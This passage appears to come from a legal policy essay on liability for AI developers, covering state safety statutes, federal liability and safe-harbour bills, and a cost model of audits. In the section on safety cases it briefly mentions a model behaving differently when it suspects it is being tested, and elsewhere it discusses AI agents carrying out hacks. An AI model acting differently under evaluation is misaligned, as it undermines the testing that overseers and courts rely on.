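But a court would still have to decide whether the fiduciary had been thorough, so the proposal gives less certainty than the old lists did. Federal judges also no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so some might refuse to apply the presumption. A legislature that wants an AI safe harbour to bind the courts would do better to create it by statute and let an expert body update the details.

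### Records that developers must keep anyway

Some of the records a prudence review would need will exist even if no legislature creates a safe harbour. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds independent annual audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

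None of the three laws appears to give developers a defence against claims for damages, or injured people a new right to sue over a missing framework or audit. They could still affect civil cases indirectly. A claimant could compare what a developer did with what its framework promised, as the New York courts compared the trustee's conduct in *Hunter* with its own policies. In many states, breaking a safety statute also counts as carelessness, or as strong evidence of it, if the breach leads to the type of harm the statute was meant to prevent. Obeying the statute is normally only some evidence of care. Because these laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, they would matter more in a case about a large cyberattack than in one about a single suicide.

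Developers may respond by promising less in their frameworks. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of two weeks of testing in long conversations. The Illinois audits could reduce this problem if the auditors judge whether the promises are adequate, but not if they only check that the company kept them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further than a general framework. It describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case would be unusually helpful to a court because it records the claims the developer relied on before anyone knew the outcome. For example, the developer might have assumed that a model behaves the same way whether or not it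 suspects it is being tested. A court could then ask what evidence the developer had for that assumption at the time.

But the people who write a safety case usually want the reviewers to approve the model, so they may leave out awkward results. A safety case would be much stronger evidence of care if it included staff objections and explained why the company rejected them. A court should probably give little weight to one that contains only reasons to release the model.

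AI executives also signed safety commitments at the White House on September 29, 2026. The document describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should implement, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The words "morally binding" suggest that nobody can sue to enforce the commitments, but a claimant could still cite them as evidence of the precautions that the leading companies considered reasonable.

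### Bills that would increase liability

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a federal "duty of care" that would require AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). It was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

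This resembles a prudence review done before anything has gone wrong. However, the reported terms give the government the power to act and do not mention claims by injured people. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on its final wording, it could end some of the record-keeping that California, New York and Illinois require.

The talks had stalled by September 29. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, the Republican negotiator, said a committee could take up the bill only after the November election. Trump had also suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

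A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the main federal law against hacking to address hacking by AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may not make clear who is responsible for such attacks. Yeh (2026), writing in Chinese for the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, explains that under the bill, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

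Roll Call reported that, before the bill appeared, Hawley had described it as making companies liable for "reckless design". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that had never tested its agent might escape liability under a recklessness rule, but the bill's "should have known" wording would cover it. That wording applies constructive knowledge to a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Courts might therefore read it narrowly, which could also weaken it in civil cases.

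Under this bill, a developer could defend itself by proving that its safeguards were reasonable, so careful process would still matter. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing on the subject, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill. It does not appear to have become law by early December.

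Two other proposals would make it easier to sue developers. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin are sponsoring the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). Federal and state attorneys general could also sue over defective designs and missing warnings, among other things, according to the committee's one-page summary. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft when she announced it on October 7 (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

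Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills that were still waiting in committees in December. Any bill that has not passed before a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Bills that would protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers protection from liability in exchange for publishing their models' specifications. Professionals who used the models, such as doctors and lawyers, would remain responsible for checking the output. PYMNTS, a financial news site, quotes Lummis as saying that this "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". The exchange makes some sense for professionals, who can read the specifications and have their own duty of care. It would be much less fair to a patient harmed by an error that the developer could have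 spotted but the doctor could not.

Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would go further and shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would qualify only if it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead impose strict liability at similar thresholds. SB 3444 does not appear to have passed, and Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

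The shield in SB 3444 would apply even to harms that a developer could have prevented with ordinary care. A company might publish an honest report showing very little testing and still qualify, unless a court found it reckless. Public criticism might shame the company into doing better, but the victims would have no claim for ordinary carelessness.

### Real care or good paperwork?

These designs differ mainly in how much someone outside the company would examine before a court had to decide.

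| Design | Who sets the steps | Who checks | Effect of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's main version | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, every year | Ends most claims about misuse |
| Ball's weaker version | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, every year | Court presumes reasonable care |
| Labor Department proposal | A government agency | A court, after a lawsuit begins | Court presumes a reasonable choice |
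| Illinois SB 3444 | The legislature requires reports, but the developer writes its own protocol | A court, after a lawsuit begins | Ends most claims about critical harms |

A statute that protected trustees for keeping the right documents could protect the wrong ones. It might have cleared the bank in the Janes case, which kept reviewing its Kodak holding but did little about the danger. It might also have exposed Karen Loud's employer to liability, because she followed Clorox carefully but left no notes to show it.

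The effect on developers depends on how often the checks catch carelessness. Suppose $20 million of testing and safeguards would prevent $100 million of expected harm, and a developer that spends this money will owe nothing. If it doesn't spend the money, victims will recover half of the damages they are owed. The developer could then expect to pay $50 million, so it spends the $20 million instead.

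Suppose a statute fully protects any developer that files a report, and filing costs almost nothing. The developer will file the report and skip the safeguards. If auditors inspect the safeguards and remove the protection from careless developers, skipping them costs the developer $50 million multiplied by the chance that the auditors notice. It will spend the $20 million on safeguards only if that chance is above 40 percent. With weaker audits, the public would be better off without the safe harbour.

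A presumption is less dangerous than complete protection when the audits are poor. Suppose it reduces the victims' expected recovery from 50 percent to 30 percent. A careless developer would then expect to pay at least $30 million, even if the auditors noticed nothing, so it would still do better to spend the $20 million. But careful developers would still have to defend lawsuits, and juries would sometimes blame them unfairly. Complete protection is easier to justify if the auditors have proved reliable, and nobody yet knows whether AI auditors will be reliable.

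A legislature could therefore begin with a presumption and strengthen it later if the audits work well. It could require auditors to rerun some of the developer's tests and try new ones, instead of only reading its reports. The presumption should cover only the kinds of harm that the auditors examined, since a cybersecurity audit doesn't test how a model answers questions about epilepsy medicine. It should also stop protecting a developer that learns of a danger between audits and does nothing. Otherwise the developer could ignore reports of injuries until its next audit.
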